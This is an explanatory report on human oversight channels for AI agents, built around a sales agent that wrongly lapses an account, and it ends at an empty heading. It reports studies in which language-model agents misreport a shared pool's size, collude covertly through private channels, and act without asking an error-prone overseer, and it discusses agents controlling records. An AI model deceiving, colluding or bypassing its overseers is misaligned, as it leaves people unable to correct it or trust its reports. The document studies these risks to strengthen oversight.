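# Channels for human oversight of AI agents and which power asymmetries defeat them

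## What an oversight channel is

Human oversight of AI agents means checking what these systems do, objecting when they go wrong and getting the errors corrected. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks and can change things in the world without a person approving each step. Unlike a chatbot that only answers questions, an agent takes a goal, plans how to reach it, and then edits the files and sends the messages the plan calls for. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) observes that users of agents delegate the choice of procedure as well as the actions themselves. Errors can enter both when the model turns the goal into a plan and when it carries the plan out, and the results the paper lists include altered data and deleted files.

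An oversight channel is the route by which a person's objection can reach someone able to change what an AI agent does. Human oversight is the usual safeguard for AI systems. Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires it for high-risk systems, and when OpenAI announced ChatGPT's agent mode in 2025, it told users they were "always in control" because they could interrupt the agent or stop a task at any point. Such an assurance is only as reliable as the oversight channel behind it, which has more parts than a stop button.

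### An altered record

Suppose an AI agent has access to the shared workspace where a sales team keeps its customer records, mail and calendars. The sales manager asks the agent to tidy up accounts that have gone quiet. The agent finds a customer with no logged activity for sixty days, changes the record from "renewing" to "lapsed", and sends the customer a message withdrawing the renewal offer. The message is sent under the name of Dana, who manages the account and has been negotiating the renewal by phone. Dana finds it in her sent folder the next morning and objects.

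The company is the principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf an agent acts. The customer and Dana, whose name is on the message, are affected parties, meaning that the action affects them but they did not delegate the task. An overseer is a person entitled to check, correct or object to an agent's actions, whether or not they assigned the task. Dana is also an overseer if company policy lets her correct the agent's entries on her own accounts, but not if she can only complain to a colleague. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the overseer from the operator, who does the task with the AI system. In its hospital example, an emergency clinician reads a head scan with the tool's help, and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. In a sales team, one person may do both jobs within the same hour.

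The agent need not have broken any rule, since it had permission to edit records and send mail. Tech Policy Press' *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* traces a series of incidents to permissions that cover single operations but not the outcomes those operations add up to. Nobody at the company authorised the loss of a customer, and no permission setting would have flagged it, so somebody had to object.

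### Seven links

Sociologists of law have long treated complaints as sequences that can break off at any step. In *The Emergence and Transformation of Disputes*, Felstiner, Abel and Sarat separated three steps: a person perceives an injury (naming), holds someone responsible for it (blaming) and asks that party for a remedy (claiming). Kritzer, building on their work, described lawsuits as a series of stages with barriers between them. An objection to an agent's action has to go beyond a claim and lead to a changed record and a mended relationship, and it helps to divide this process into seven links.

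| Link | What has to happen | In Dana's case |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Someone learns that the agent has acted or is about to | Dana sees the message in her sent folder |
| Evidence | That person can show what the agent did and on what basis | A log shows the edit, the message and the sixty-day rule behind them |
| Filing | The objection enters a place where someone has to deal with it | Dana opens a ticket that goes to the manager |
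| Hearing | Someone weighs the objection against the agent's account | The manager reads the log beside Dana's phone notes |
| Ruling | That person decides who is right | The manager finds that the account was live |
| Effect | The decision changes what the agent does and what it has altered | The record returns to "renewing", and the agent stops writing in staff members' names |
| Repair | Someone undoes or makes good the harm already done | Dana calls the customer and restores the offer |

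The early links matter because, as Passi and Singh remark, a pause button does not help a user who cannot tell what the agent has done. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) sets a demanding standard for evidence, under which authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions and actions. This takes a log of inputs, tool calls, outputs and reasoning, including the plans the agent rejected. But Dana may not be an authorised party, and a complete log that only the IT department may open does not help her object. The document also asks developers for interfaces through which end users can inspect what an agent did on their behalf, but this agent was acting for Dana's manager.

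Effect and repair are easy to confuse. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026), an audit of 63 public artifacts about AI agents, coded contestability and recovery separately. Contestability is a route through which a person can challenge an action and obtain review or remedy. Recovery is a route to undo, compensate for, pause or otherwise repair an external effect. Retrying a task does not by itself count as recovery. If the agent in the sales team reran its tidy-up and classified the account correctly this time, the customer would still have the withdrawal in its inbox.

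A sound objection has to get through all seven links, so modest weaknesses in each add up. If each link worked nine times in ten, independently of the others, the objection would get through 0.9⁷ ≈ 48 per cent of the time. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) suggests a rough measure that also multiplies the stages, coverage × detection × remediation. A firm that reviews 80 per cent of an agent's actions, catches half the errors in them and fixes 90 per cent of what it catches has dealt with 36 per cent of the errors. Independence is an optimistic assumption, though, because a single structural advantage (private information, speed, persuasive skill, control of records or resources, or a position that makes the agent disruptive to stop) can break several links at once. If the agent itself writes the log, for example, notice, evidence and hearing all depend on that one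 source.

Sometimes the whole sequence works. *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026) describes how Missouri's health department published a new algorithm for deciding eligibility for Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, before using it. Legal aid groups and a formal audit found systemic errors, and the department delayed the launch. Publication provided the notice, and there was nothing to repair because the algorithm had not yet decided any cases.

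### Five powers

"Having a say" over an agent can mean any of five powers. Advice is an opinion that the decision-maker may ignore. An objection is a disagreement that someone has a duty to consider. A veto blocks a proposed action before it happens. A stop halts an action, or the whole agent, while it runs. An appeal asks someone else to re-examine a decision already made, and it helps only to the extent that they have the authority to reverse it.

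OpenAI's assurance covered a veto, which means the agent asks permission before consequential actions, and a stop, which means it can be interrupted. Both belong to the user who set the task, and Dana was not that user. By the time she knew of the message, it was too late for a veto. A stop would have spared the next customer on the list but would not have undone the message already sent. She could still object and, if the manager ruled against her, appeal.

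The timing matters because an overseer who can respond only after the fact may face a fait accompli. *Abdication or Delegation?*, by the political scientist McCubbins, examines this problem in how the US Congress governs the federal agencies to which it delegates. An agency has agenda control when it may act without getting consent in advance. McCubbins argues that agenda control does damage when the agency's interests conflict with those of Congress and Congress has no effective check with which to overturn the decision. An AI agent with standing permission to send mail has agenda control over the mail. It can cause trouble even without interests of its own, for example by following a sixty-day rule that fits the account badly.

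### Police patrols and fire alarms

Research on Congress also supplied the standard terms for how overseers find out that something is wrong. McCubbins and Schwartz (1984), in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked*, distinguished "police patrols" from "fire alarms". In a police patrol, legislators inspect agencies for misconduct whether or not anyone has complained. In a fire-alarm system, they wait until affected groups complain and then step in. McCubbins later explained that politicians prefer alarms because alarms let them spend little time searching, hear about problems their constituents care about, and take credit for the fix. He also thought alarms probably secured better compliance.

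Someone has to set up the alarms. McCubbins pointed to the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires US agencies to give notice before adopting a policy, take comments from interested parties, base decisions on the evidence and make records available. These duties give outsiders the information and the opportunity to call on Congress. Of the seven links, the statute guarantees notice, evidence and filing to people the agency might prefer not to hear from.

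Complaint channels for AI agents work like fire alarms, since oversight begins only when someone affected by an action reports it. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies several in the EU AI Act. Citizens can complain to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce the Act. Companies that build on a general-purpose model can complain to the EU's AI Office about the model's provider, and whistleblowers who report breaches have legal protection. A monitoring team that reads agents' logs all day works like a patrol, since it looks for problems without waiting for a report. Complaints and monitoring can inform each other. In one of Gaube and colleagues' examples, a compliance officer orders a hospital's model to be retrained based on patients' reports.

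Alarms have known faults that come from the people who raise them. *Fire Alarms and Democratic Accountability* (Cameron and Gordon, 2021) calls these people sentinels and reviews what formal models have found about them. A client of a government office complains when the office refuses a benefit but keeps quiet when it grants one by mistake. Similarly, if the agent had offered Dana's customer an unauthorised discount, the customer would probably not have reported it. A sentinel with extreme views raises the alarm over trifles until the overseer stops listening, and the same happens to a worker who contests every edit the agent makes. The paper's own analysis of elections finds that voters may dismiss a challenger's alarm as fake unless they can check it with almost no effort. A manager who would need a day to read the log is in a similar position and can more easily let the agent's change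 stand. Alarms therefore cannot fully replace patrols, because errors that please the person affected will surface only if someone looks for them.

### What the overseer needs

An oversight channel ends with a person who has to be able to act. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) hold in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that someone oversees a system effectively if and only if they meet four conditions. Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access is sufficient, though not perfect, knowledge of the situation, including which interventions exist and what they would do. Self-control is the capacity to choose a course of action and follow through, which exhaustion or hours of uneventful monitoring can weaken. Fitting intentions are those that suit the role, which means the overseer has to want to reduce the risk.

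On their account, the first three together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also means well. They treat effectiveness as a matter of degree, and how much is enough varies with the setting. They also warn of "pseudo-options", controls that only seem to change anything, such as a broken stop button or overseer input that the workplace ignores by default. Someone left with pseudo-options can still take the blame, and Passi and Singh borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for people in that position.

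The conditions are not independent in practice. In the experiment behind *Don't blame me* (2026), participants oversaw a drone that crashed. Those without a meaningful choice saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash, as one would expect, but they also felt less knowledgeable than those who had a choice. Competing goals can also weaken an overseer's intentions. Sterz and colleagues describe a hiring manager who must correct a system's unfairness while also inviting only the strongest candidates. The sales manager may face a similar conflict if head office counts how many accounts the team clears by the end of the quarter.

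Sterz and colleagues wrote their definition for one person, though they note that it could be adapted to groups. No one person in the sales team meets all four of its conditions. Dana knows the account was live but cannot change the agent's settings, and the manager can change them but does not know about the phone calls. An oversight channel can be understood as a way of meeting the four conditions with several people, using links that carry Dana's knowledge to the manager, who has the authority to act on it.

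### Oversight and control

Both Sterz and colleagues and Gaube and colleagues count intervention while a system runs as oversight. Manheim and Homewood class it as control, which they define as operational and happening before or during an action. They use "oversight" for policy and governance, or for what happens after the fact. Control aims to prevent failures, while oversight often detects them, remedies them or gives people reasons to avoid the next one. By these definitions, a veto and a stop are control, and an appeal to human review is remedial oversight.

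The boundary between control and oversight depends on how one draws the system. Their example is an automated production line with human quality inspectors, which one can describe as a machine plus separate oversight or as a single system with built-in control. In the sales team's case, if the agent's messages waited an hour in an outbox that Dana could see, her objection within that hour would work as control, whereas her objection the next morning is oversight. Their claim that all preventive oversight ultimately depends on control holds however one draws the system. Dana's complaint can prevent a second message only if somebody who can restrain the agent acts on it.

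### When a channel is defeated

In this report, a channel is defeated when it exists and people can use it, but a justified objection doesn't change the outcome. A company that gives its staff no way to object has no channel, which is a different fault and easier to see.

Suppose the customer had told the manager a day earlier that it was leaving, and Dana had missed the note. The manager hears her out, checks the log, shows her the note and lets the change stand. Dana was wrong about the account, so the channel worked even though her objection changed nothing. Similarly, under European human rights law, a legal remedy can be effective even if a favourable outcome is not certain. Dana may still have a sound complaint about the use of her name, but that is a separate objection, which the note does not resolve.

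Suppose Dana was right, but the customer read the message at eight in the morning and had signed with a competitor by nine. Dana objects at ten, and the manager upholds her objection before noon. The record is changed back to "renewing", which is no longer true. Every step from notice to ruling worked, but speed alone was enough to defeat the channel. Manheim and Homewood note that review after the fact can still keep a failure from happening again and give managers a reason to reduce risks in advance, but those benefits go to later customers. If the company could fully make good the loss, the harm would not have been irreversible in the sense that matters, and the channel would not have been defeated.

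Under this definition, someone other than the channel's own arbiter has to know whether an objection was justified. Otherwise, a manager who rejected every objection would count as running a perfect channel. A high rejection rate proves little by itself, because it could mean that workers complain too much or that the manager always sides with the log. Experimenters can avoid this problem by planting errors whose answers they know. In a working office, the best available sign is usually that sound objections repeatedly fail at the same link and against the same agent.

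## How position and resources give an agent power over its overseer

An agent that wins most disputes with its overseers may simply be good at its job. If the sales team's agent judges accounts more accurately than Dana does, it will often win because it is right. Unlike skill, a structural advantage helps the agent even when it is wrong. It comes from the agent's position, access or design, and it persists from case to case. Each of the six main kinds could defeat Dana's objection in a different way.

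| Advantage | What the agent has | How it could defeat Dana's objection |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Facts the overseer cannot observe | The manager cannot tell why the agent chose this account |
| Speed and volume | More actions than people can check in time | The customer signs elsewhere before Dana sees the message |
| Persuasion | Arguments that sway people whatever their merit | The agent's fluent account outweighs Dana's phone notes |
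| Control of records | The ability to write or change the evidence | The log leaves out the sixty-day rule |
| Control of resources | The ability to grant or withhold what others need | The agent has already moved the renewal discount to another account |
| Dependence | A role that people cannot easily fill without it | The manager will not pause the agent in the last week of the quarter |

Persuasion is a borderline case because it is a skill. It belongs in the table because it comes with the model and can make weak arguments convincing as well as strong ones. Most of the other advantages come from the job, so a less capable model with the same access and the same people relying on it would have them too.

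### Formal and real authority

Human oversight corrects an AI agent's errors if a person has the right to overrule the agent, the person uses that right when the agent is wrong, and the decision takes effect. People often assume that all three conditions hold, but each can fail.

Someone usually has the formal right to overrule an agent, but *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that a system's technical access may exceed its authorisation, and that written restrictions work only where procedures and technical controls enforce them. If company policy forbids the agent to withdraw offers but its mail permissions let it send anything, the manager has only formal authority over offers.

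The weakest premise is that an overseer who has the right to overrule an agent will do so when the agent is wrong. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explained why a sensible boss often won't. They distinguish formal authority, which is the right to decide, from real authority, which is effective control over decisions. For instance, shareholders have formal authority over a company's board but often have little control over what it does.

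In their model, a principal and a subordinate choose one project from several that look alike until someone investigates, or choose none. Each puts effort into investigating and learns either everything about the payoffs or nothing. If the principal is informed, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he recommends his favourite and she approves it, because she would gain nothing by refusing and might pick something worse herself. If neither is informed, they choose no project, because some are so bad that neither would choose blindly.

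If the principal is informed with probability *E* and the subordinate is independently informed with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*)*e*. Suppose an overseer has formal authority over every case but is informed in one case in ten, while an AI agent is independently informed in nine in ten. The overseer knowingly decides 10 per cent of cases, the agent in effect decides 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent, and the remaining 9 per cent stay at the default.

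The formal right to decide matters in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. It can change the outcome only when both sides are informed, because otherwise the informed side gets its way whoever holds the right. Both are informed in 0.1 × 0.9 = 9 per cent of cases, and in some of those they want the same thing.

The principal loses less when her interests are closer to the subordinate's. Aghion and Tirole measure this closeness with a congruence parameter, α, the fraction of her best possible profit *B* that she can expect from the subordinate's favourite project. Before the cost of investigating, her expected profit is *EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*. With the probabilities above, she can expect about 83 per cent of *B* if α is 0.9, but about half if α is 0.5.

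The model assumes that α is above zero, so the two sides' interests coincide at least in part. Without that assumption, it would not make sense to approve proposals unread, and a principal who knew that the subordinate's favourites would harm her on average would do better to refuse them all. Aghion and Tirole also consider a milder case, in which one of the serious candidate projects would lose the principal money. If the subordinate can supply verifiable evidence, she can withhold approval until he has ruled that project out. Her formal authority then has some force even when she is uninformed, but only because nothing happens until she agrees. An AI agent with agenda control reverses this default, so a manager who knows nothing about the sales agent's edit has in effect approved it.

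A better-informed agent also gives its overseer less reason to check. In the model, the benefit of a small increase in the principal's chance of being informed is proportional to 1 − α*e*, where *e* is the agent's chance of being informed. With α at 0.5, raising *e* from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts that benefit from 0.75*B* to 0.55*B*. Greater trust, represented by a higher α, has the same effect. Principals also check less carefully when they have many subordinates or face urgent decisions, and when several principals share the benefit of checking, each may leave it to the others.

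Aghion and Tirole see an advantage in this loss of control. A human subordinate who expects his boss to overrule him has less reason to investigate, so a boss too busy to interfere gets more initiative from her staff. A manager's promise not to interfere presumably doesn't make an AI agent investigate harder, so a company that supervises its agents lightly loses control without gaining this benefit.

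Researchers disagree about how much else of the theory applies to software. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) holds that the formal vocabulary of delegation transfers cleanly, but that economists built the theory for agents who maximise their own utility under a contract. Human subordinates pick up the reasons behind a task through conversation and shared habits, but the paper argues that for an AI agent, someone has to set those reasons out in advance, in a form the agent can track and the principal can inspect later. *The Authority Resolution Framework* (2026) goes further, arguing that an AI agent has no interest in gathering authority for its own sake because it pursues whatever objective people configure. On this view, the gap between formal authority and actual control persists but shifts to whoever designs and configures the agent.

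This is a fair description of Dana's case, because somebody chose the sixty-day rule. But Aghion and Tirole's result doesn't require the agent to be ambitious, since a badly chosen rule lowers α just as a selfish motive would. The objection does change where Dana has to take her complaint. If an outside supplier set the rule and only the supplier can change it, the manager may agree with her but be unable to help.

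*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that a system can gain real authority by proposing the options and framing the trade-offs, even while managers keep the formal sign-off. For example, if an agent offers a manager three ways to close a quiet account and no way to keep it open, she will lose the customer whichever one she chooses.

Real authority is hard to measure. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, looking at who benefits from decisions, and finding out whose favour people in the organisation seek. They warn that the count misleads when subordinates hold back proposals they expect their superiors to reject. For an AI agent, the count is also ambiguous because a manager who never overrules the agent may have an excellent one or may have no idea what it is doing.

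### Control of a shared resource

The remaining premise, that overruling the agent takes effect, can fail when the agent controls something the decision depends on. If the agent has already given the renewal discount to another customer, the manager can rule for Dana but can't restore the offer. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) tested how control over a shared resource affects a group of language-model agents. Its simulation, SovSIM, adapts an experiment with human participants from *Bosses and Kings* (Cox, Ostrom and Walker, 2011).

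Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve rounds. In each round, an agent may take up to $30 in steps of $3. It earns $1 for each $3 it takes, plus a quarter of whatever stays in the pool. Taking $3 therefore gains an agent 25 cents but costs the group $2. What remains then doubles, up to the $120 limit, so the group can take $60 from a full pool every round without shrinking it. If less than $12 remains, the pool collapses.

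Borah compared four versions. In the first, the equal version, all the agents choose at once. In the second, a "boss" chooses last, after seeing what the other three took, but has the same $30 cap. In the third, a "king" also chooses last and may take everything left. In the fourth, the king can also announce a false pool size to the others, who see only the announcement. Each of eleven models played each version five times, with copies of the same model in all four seats.

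Unequal power made the pool much less likely to last. Compared with the equal version, the share of games that survived all twelve rounds fell by 34.5 per cent with a boss, 72.7 per cent with a king and 87.3 per cent with a king who could misreport. The boss differs from the king only in having a cap on what it can take, and removing that cap more than doubled the fall in survival. Limiting what an agent may draw from a shared budget therefore looks like a promising fix, and it does not require the overseer to follow the agent's reasoning.

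Some models behaved well with power. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, kept the pool going in every game with a boss or a king, and in three of five with a king who could misreport. Gemini-3.1-Flash also survived every game with an ordinary king. GPT-5 survived every game with a boss but none with a king. The outcome therefore depends on the model as well as its position, but the weaker agents in the successful games survived because the powerful agent showed restraint, which they had no way to enforce.

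GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model, chose a sustainable amount in all 50 questions of a separate test, yet its pool collapsed within a round or two when one copy was king. Borah replaced "king" and "peasant" with neutral letters for two models and found almost no change, so they were probably not acting out stories about monarchs. Kings that could misreport the pool's size did so in 108 of 115 rounds across six models, and most of those models understated it. All the agents had the payoff formula in their instructions, so a desire for power as such isn't needed to explain these results. They fit the claim in *The Authority Resolution Framework* that agents pursue the objective they receive.

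People in the same position also took more than their share, though less than the greediest models. In Borah's comparison, the human kings in 19 single-round games took $18.16 on average, against $17.40 for GPT-4o and $72.60 for GPT-4o-mini in their first rounds. Cox and colleagues also ran a version with equivalent payoffs in which the money came from the other players' private contributions, and the kings took only $0.63 on average. Clear ownership seems to have restrained people, but SovSIM did not include that version, so its effect on agents is unknown.

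*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studied an agent that controls resources inside a working organisation. In its simulated hospitals, department agents schedule patients for services such as radiology and surgery, while a single provisioner agent moves scarce supplies such as anaesthetics between sites. The researchers told some agents to form a coalition and gave them a private channel. They instructed the coalition either to benefit itself covertly while leaving the hospitals' overall performance unchanged, to benefit itself however much this harmed the whole, or to damage the whole even if the coalition also lost out. The main measure was regret, which is how far a result falls short of the best one available, on a scale from 0 to 1.

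Coalitions that included the provisioner achieved their aims more reliably than coalitions of departments alone. When they pursued their own benefit, their regret was only 0.02 to 0.08, compared with 0.2 to 0.32 for department-only coalitions with the covert instruction. With the provisioner involved, regret for the whole system stayed between 0.04 and 0.09, about the same as with honest agents, so an overseer who watched only the hospitals' total performance would have noticed nothing. The signs would have been in how the departments fared against one another, which makes complaints from the losing departments valuable. Provisioner coalitions that set out to do damage raised overall regret to between 0.16 and 0.3.

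Because the researchers gave the agents their aims, these figures show what an agent with the supplies could do but are weak evidence of how often one would do it. In a separate test, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents a private channel without telling them to collude. The pair's advantage over the other agents rose in 11 of 19 models, but about half would show a rise by chance if the channel had no effect. The evidence for the repairs looks stronger, since auditing the private channel and checking agents' claims both reduced collusion significantly. The researchers also recommend stricter access controls or independent verification for agents like the provisioner, but did not test access controls.

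Simulations without people are good at isolating a cause. Every agent in a SovSIM game ran on the same model, so the king's power over the others cannot have come from greater intelligence. But the weaker agents could not talk to one another, complain, impose penalties or remove the king, and Borah notes that real communities often rely on communication and sanctions to protect what they share. The experiment therefore shows what happens to a resource without an oversight channel, not whether a channel that included people would have held the king to a fair share or how soon they would have noticed the problem.

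### Dependence

An overseer may know that the agent is wrong and have the power to correct it, yet let the error stand because correcting it would cause the overseer a greater loss. Aghion and Tirole capture this in a variant of their model called contingent delegation. The subordinate acts without prior approval, and the principal reviews the result and may reverse it, but reversal causes her a loss. She reverses the decision only when leaving it alone would cause her a greater one. Their political example is a president, whose authority a legislature can take away only through impeachment.

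The more a company depends on an agent, the more it costs to stop the agent, and a rational overseer will tolerate any error that costs less than stopping it. Restoring Dana's record is easy, but preventing the next mistake may mean pausing the agent. Suppose a pause would cost the company $5,000 in delayed work and each wrongly lapsed account costs it $300. It would then take seventeen lapsed accounts to justify a pause. A manager who considers each complaint separately could refuse to pause the agent all seventeen times, and each refusal would look reasonable. Keeping a running total would expose the problem. Letting the manager suspend only the sixty-day rule would also help, because that would cost less than pausing the agent and so take fewer errors to justify.

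Dependence can build up without anybody choosing it. The manager gives the agent renewals because it handled reminders well, then pricing because it handled renewals well, and the people who used to do the pricing move to other jobs. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) describes the same process in governments. Legislatures that see a highly capable AI system perform well in one domain may delegate another, and then another. Each delegation has proper democratic authorisation, and the legislatures keep the formal right to take the powers back, but together the delegations erode the legislatures' own authority.

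### When several checks fail together

Rost's main argument concerns a much wider gap in ability than the one between Dana's manager and a sales agent. Rost imagines an AI system far more capable than any human institution, with a limited role in government. Its constitution restricts what it may decide, people can suspend or dissolve the system, and its mandate needs regular renewal. Rost also assumes that the system at least tries to do its job, so the argument does not depend on the system being hostile.

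Three tests from political theory matter most for such an arrangement. Legitimacy, in the tradition of the philosopher John Rawls, requires that citizens can assess the reasons behind the use of power. Accountability requires that a body can demand an explanation, judge it and impose consequences. Non-domination, a standard from the philosopher Philip Pettit, requires that people can contest a power that could interfere with them arbitrarily, even if it never does. In ordinary institutions, one check can be weak while the others still work. For example, a central bank may explain its decisions poorly but still answer to a legislature that can replace its leaders.

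Rost argues that this independence disappears under a radical difference in capability, because all three tests rely on people being able to evaluate the system. If people cannot follow its reasoning, they cannot assess its justifications, judge its performance or tell which decisions to contest. Losing independence lets more errors through. If, for example, three checks each miss 20 per cent of serious errors, all three will miss the same error in 0.8 per cent of cases (0.2³) when they fail independently, but in 20 per cent when they rest on the same faulty judgement.

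Overseers could ignore the system's reasoning and judge it by its results. Rost takes this option seriously but thinks it becomes harder as the gap between the system and its overseers grows. The system's interventions change the world, so it is difficult to tell what would have happened without them. A system that understands the performance measures better than its overseers do can also influence those measures.

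The usual checks fail under a radical asymmetry by definition, because Rost calls an asymmetry radical when overseers can no longer evaluate the system well enough to sustain them. The argument's substantial claims are that the checks fail together and that a real system could reach that point. Rost also concedes that the legitimacy problem would become an engineering problem if better tools could make the system's reasoning understandable. Such tools would be unable to solve it only if people could not follow the reasoning even with full access to it.

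Institutions already oversee experts who know more than they do. Few legislators could run monetary policy, but with help from staff economists they can compare inflation with its target, question the central bankers and replace them. Courts have also limited the use of tools they cannot inspect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consider scores from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, but required warnings about its limitations and ruled that a score could not determine a sentence. Aghion and Tirole's model gives some reason for caution about that compromise, since a judge with little other information about the risk may simply follow the score.

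The reply works for most agents in today's workplaces. Legislators can judge a central bank without its expertise because inflation is publicly observable. Similarly, Dana doesn't need to sort thousands of accounts as well as the agent does, because she knows what one customer told her on the phone. An overseer needs some evidence that does not come from the agent, and the reply becomes weaker as that evidence becomes scarcer. Rost therefore suggests limiting a highly capable system to areas where people can assess the outcomes. In the sales team, that would mean letting the agent chase unpaid invoices, where the bank statement shows whether it succeeded, before letting it decide which customers are lost.

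## When the agent knows what its overseer cannot see

An overseer with her own evidence can check a more skilful agent, but sometimes only the agent has seen the decisive fact. Suppose Dana's calendar showed two calls with the customer in the past week, and the sales agent read the calendar before it marked the account as lapsed. The manager sees no contact for sixty days in the customer log and has no reason to ask about calls. This is an information asymmetry, because the agent knows a fact relevant to the decision that the manager does not. The oversight channel depends on the agent to mention the calls and on the manager to take the warning seriously.

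### Hidden information and hidden action

In economics, principal-agent theory studies cases in which a principal delegates a task to an agent whose aims may differ from hers and whose work she can only partly observe, and the result falls short of what she wanted. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) applies the theory's two standard cases to AI agents. Hidden information, or adverse selection, exists before the deal, as when the seller of a used car knows about a defect and the buyer does not. Hidden action, or moral hazard, comes after the deal, as when an employer cannot see how hard an employee works.

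The textbook solution to hidden action is to pay for results. In an example Rauba and colleagues use, a mine owner cannot see whether a miner works hard. The miner's find is worth either $2,000 or $500, and hard work raises the chance of the larger find from one in three to two in three. Without a bonus, the miner slacks and the owner's expected return is $1,000. A $100 bonus for the larger find gets the miner to work hard and raises the owner's expected return to about $1,433 after paying the bonus.

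Kolt (2026), in *Governing AI Agents*, doubts that financial incentives would work for AI agents. They do not value money by default, and giving one a financial stake would create the conflict of interest that agency law tries to manage. Harm also often comes from incompetence, which a bonus won't fix. The information problems still apply to AI agents. A company may be unable to tell beforehand whether a general-purpose assistant can do a specialised job, or afterwards whether it did the job well.

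The Restatement (Third) of Agency, an authoritative summary of US common law, requires human agents to make a reasonable effort to pass on facts that they know, or should know, the principal would want. Kolt finds this duty difficult to extend to AI agents because researchers cannot yet reliably establish what such a system "knows". The sales agent's log might show that it opened Dana's calendar, but not whether the two calls affected its decision.

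Rauba and colleagues identify three sources of an AI agent's private information. Its context window, the limited text a model can take in at once, holds material its supervisor never saw. Its parameters can be inspected in principle but are very hard to interpret. Its reasoning may stay hidden, and an explanation written afterwards may not match what drove the decision. Supervisors could read more of this than most do, but delegating makes little sense if checking takes longer than doing the task.

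They also argue that "scheming", in which an AI system covertly pursues goals its principal does not share, is a new name for an old problem. An agent that misbehaves out of sight is a case of hidden action. One that behaves well to win trust it can later exploit is hiding information about what type of agent it is. They concede that the line between the two is blurry because nobody signs a contract with a language model, and they treat public deployment as the nearest equivalent. The distinction is still useful for choosing a remedy. Tests before deployment might reveal that a sixty-day rule sorts accounts badly, but they cannot reveal what the agent reads in a calendar after deployment.

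### Games with a shared goal

Rauba and colleagues treat diverging goals as half of the problem. Earlier research assumed that the human and the AI share a goal, which isolates the effect of private information. In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) describe a game in which a human and a robot receive the same reward but only the human knows what earns it. They contrast this with economics, where agents are people with desires of their own. In AI, they argue, misalignment arises entirely from the information gap, because anyone who could write down the right reward could program it in. Because the reward in their game is shared, the human has a reason to teach the robot what earns it, and the robot has a reason to learn.

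A few months later, the same researchers, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, asked in *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) whether such a robot would let the human switch it off. In their game, the robot can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to allow or block it. Suppose it believes an action is 90 per cent likely to be worth +100 to her and 10 per cent likely to be worth −100. Acting at once is worth 90 − 10 = 80 on average. If the robot waits and she blocks the action only when it would harm her, the average is 90. Waiting for a rational human is never worse than acting, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either way.

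The incentive to wait fades as the robot becomes more certain, and human error can reverse it. In the same example, an overseer who gives the wrong answer one time in ten lowers the value of waiting to 80. If she errs more often than that, a robot devoted to her interests would do better to bypass her. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say, for example, that a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not give the child an off switch.

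The human in that game knows everything the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that a loyal agent may then act without asking even if its overseer is perfectly rational. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows whether her operating system is the old or the new version, and the assistant knows whether the code it has obtained is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely. Running legacy code has a payoff of 3 on the old system and -1 on the new, while running modern code has a payoff of -5 on the old system and 5 on the new.

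If the assistant always asks, the user cannot tell which kind of code she is approving. Her best policy is to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, because she then knows that any code she is asked about is modern. However, the legacy code, which no one has approved, sometimes fails on a new system.

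Giving the user more information, or letting the assistant communicate slightly more, can reduce the number of questions the assistant asks under the best policy. But if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, they lose nothing by leaving every decision to the user. The number of questions an agent asks is therefore a poor measure of how well people oversee it, because oversight depends on what people learn from those questions.

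In *The Oversight Game*, Overman and Bayati (2025) extended the single decision to a repeated interaction. At each step, the agent chooses to play (act) or ask, while the human simultaneously chooses to trust or oversee. She can change or halt the action only if the agent asks and she has chosen to oversee. Overman and Bayati chose this rule to represent settings where forced intervention is infeasible or too costly, so safety depends on the agent's willingness to defer.

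Their main theorem states that if the agent gains by switching from asking to playing, the human does not lose. It requires that the interaction be a potential game, in which one shared function tracks what either player gains by changing their own behaviour, and that the human get no separate benefit from being asked. The simplest way to meet both conditions is to give the two sides an identical reward, but then the theorem adds little to the assumption. A weaker version lets each side's reward differ from a shared one by up to κ per step. The human then loses at most 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight on each step relative to the one before. With γ at 0.99, the limit is 400κ, so the guarantee becomes loose over a long task even if interests differ only slightly.

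Overman and Bayati also trained two language models to play the game in scenarios involving tools such as email and smart locks. After training, the agent asked at 99.4 per cent of risky steps and 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The second model played the human, and both models read a description of the situation. The result shows that two systems can learn when to check with each other, but not what happens when only one of them can see the danger.

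### The robot and the broken bracket

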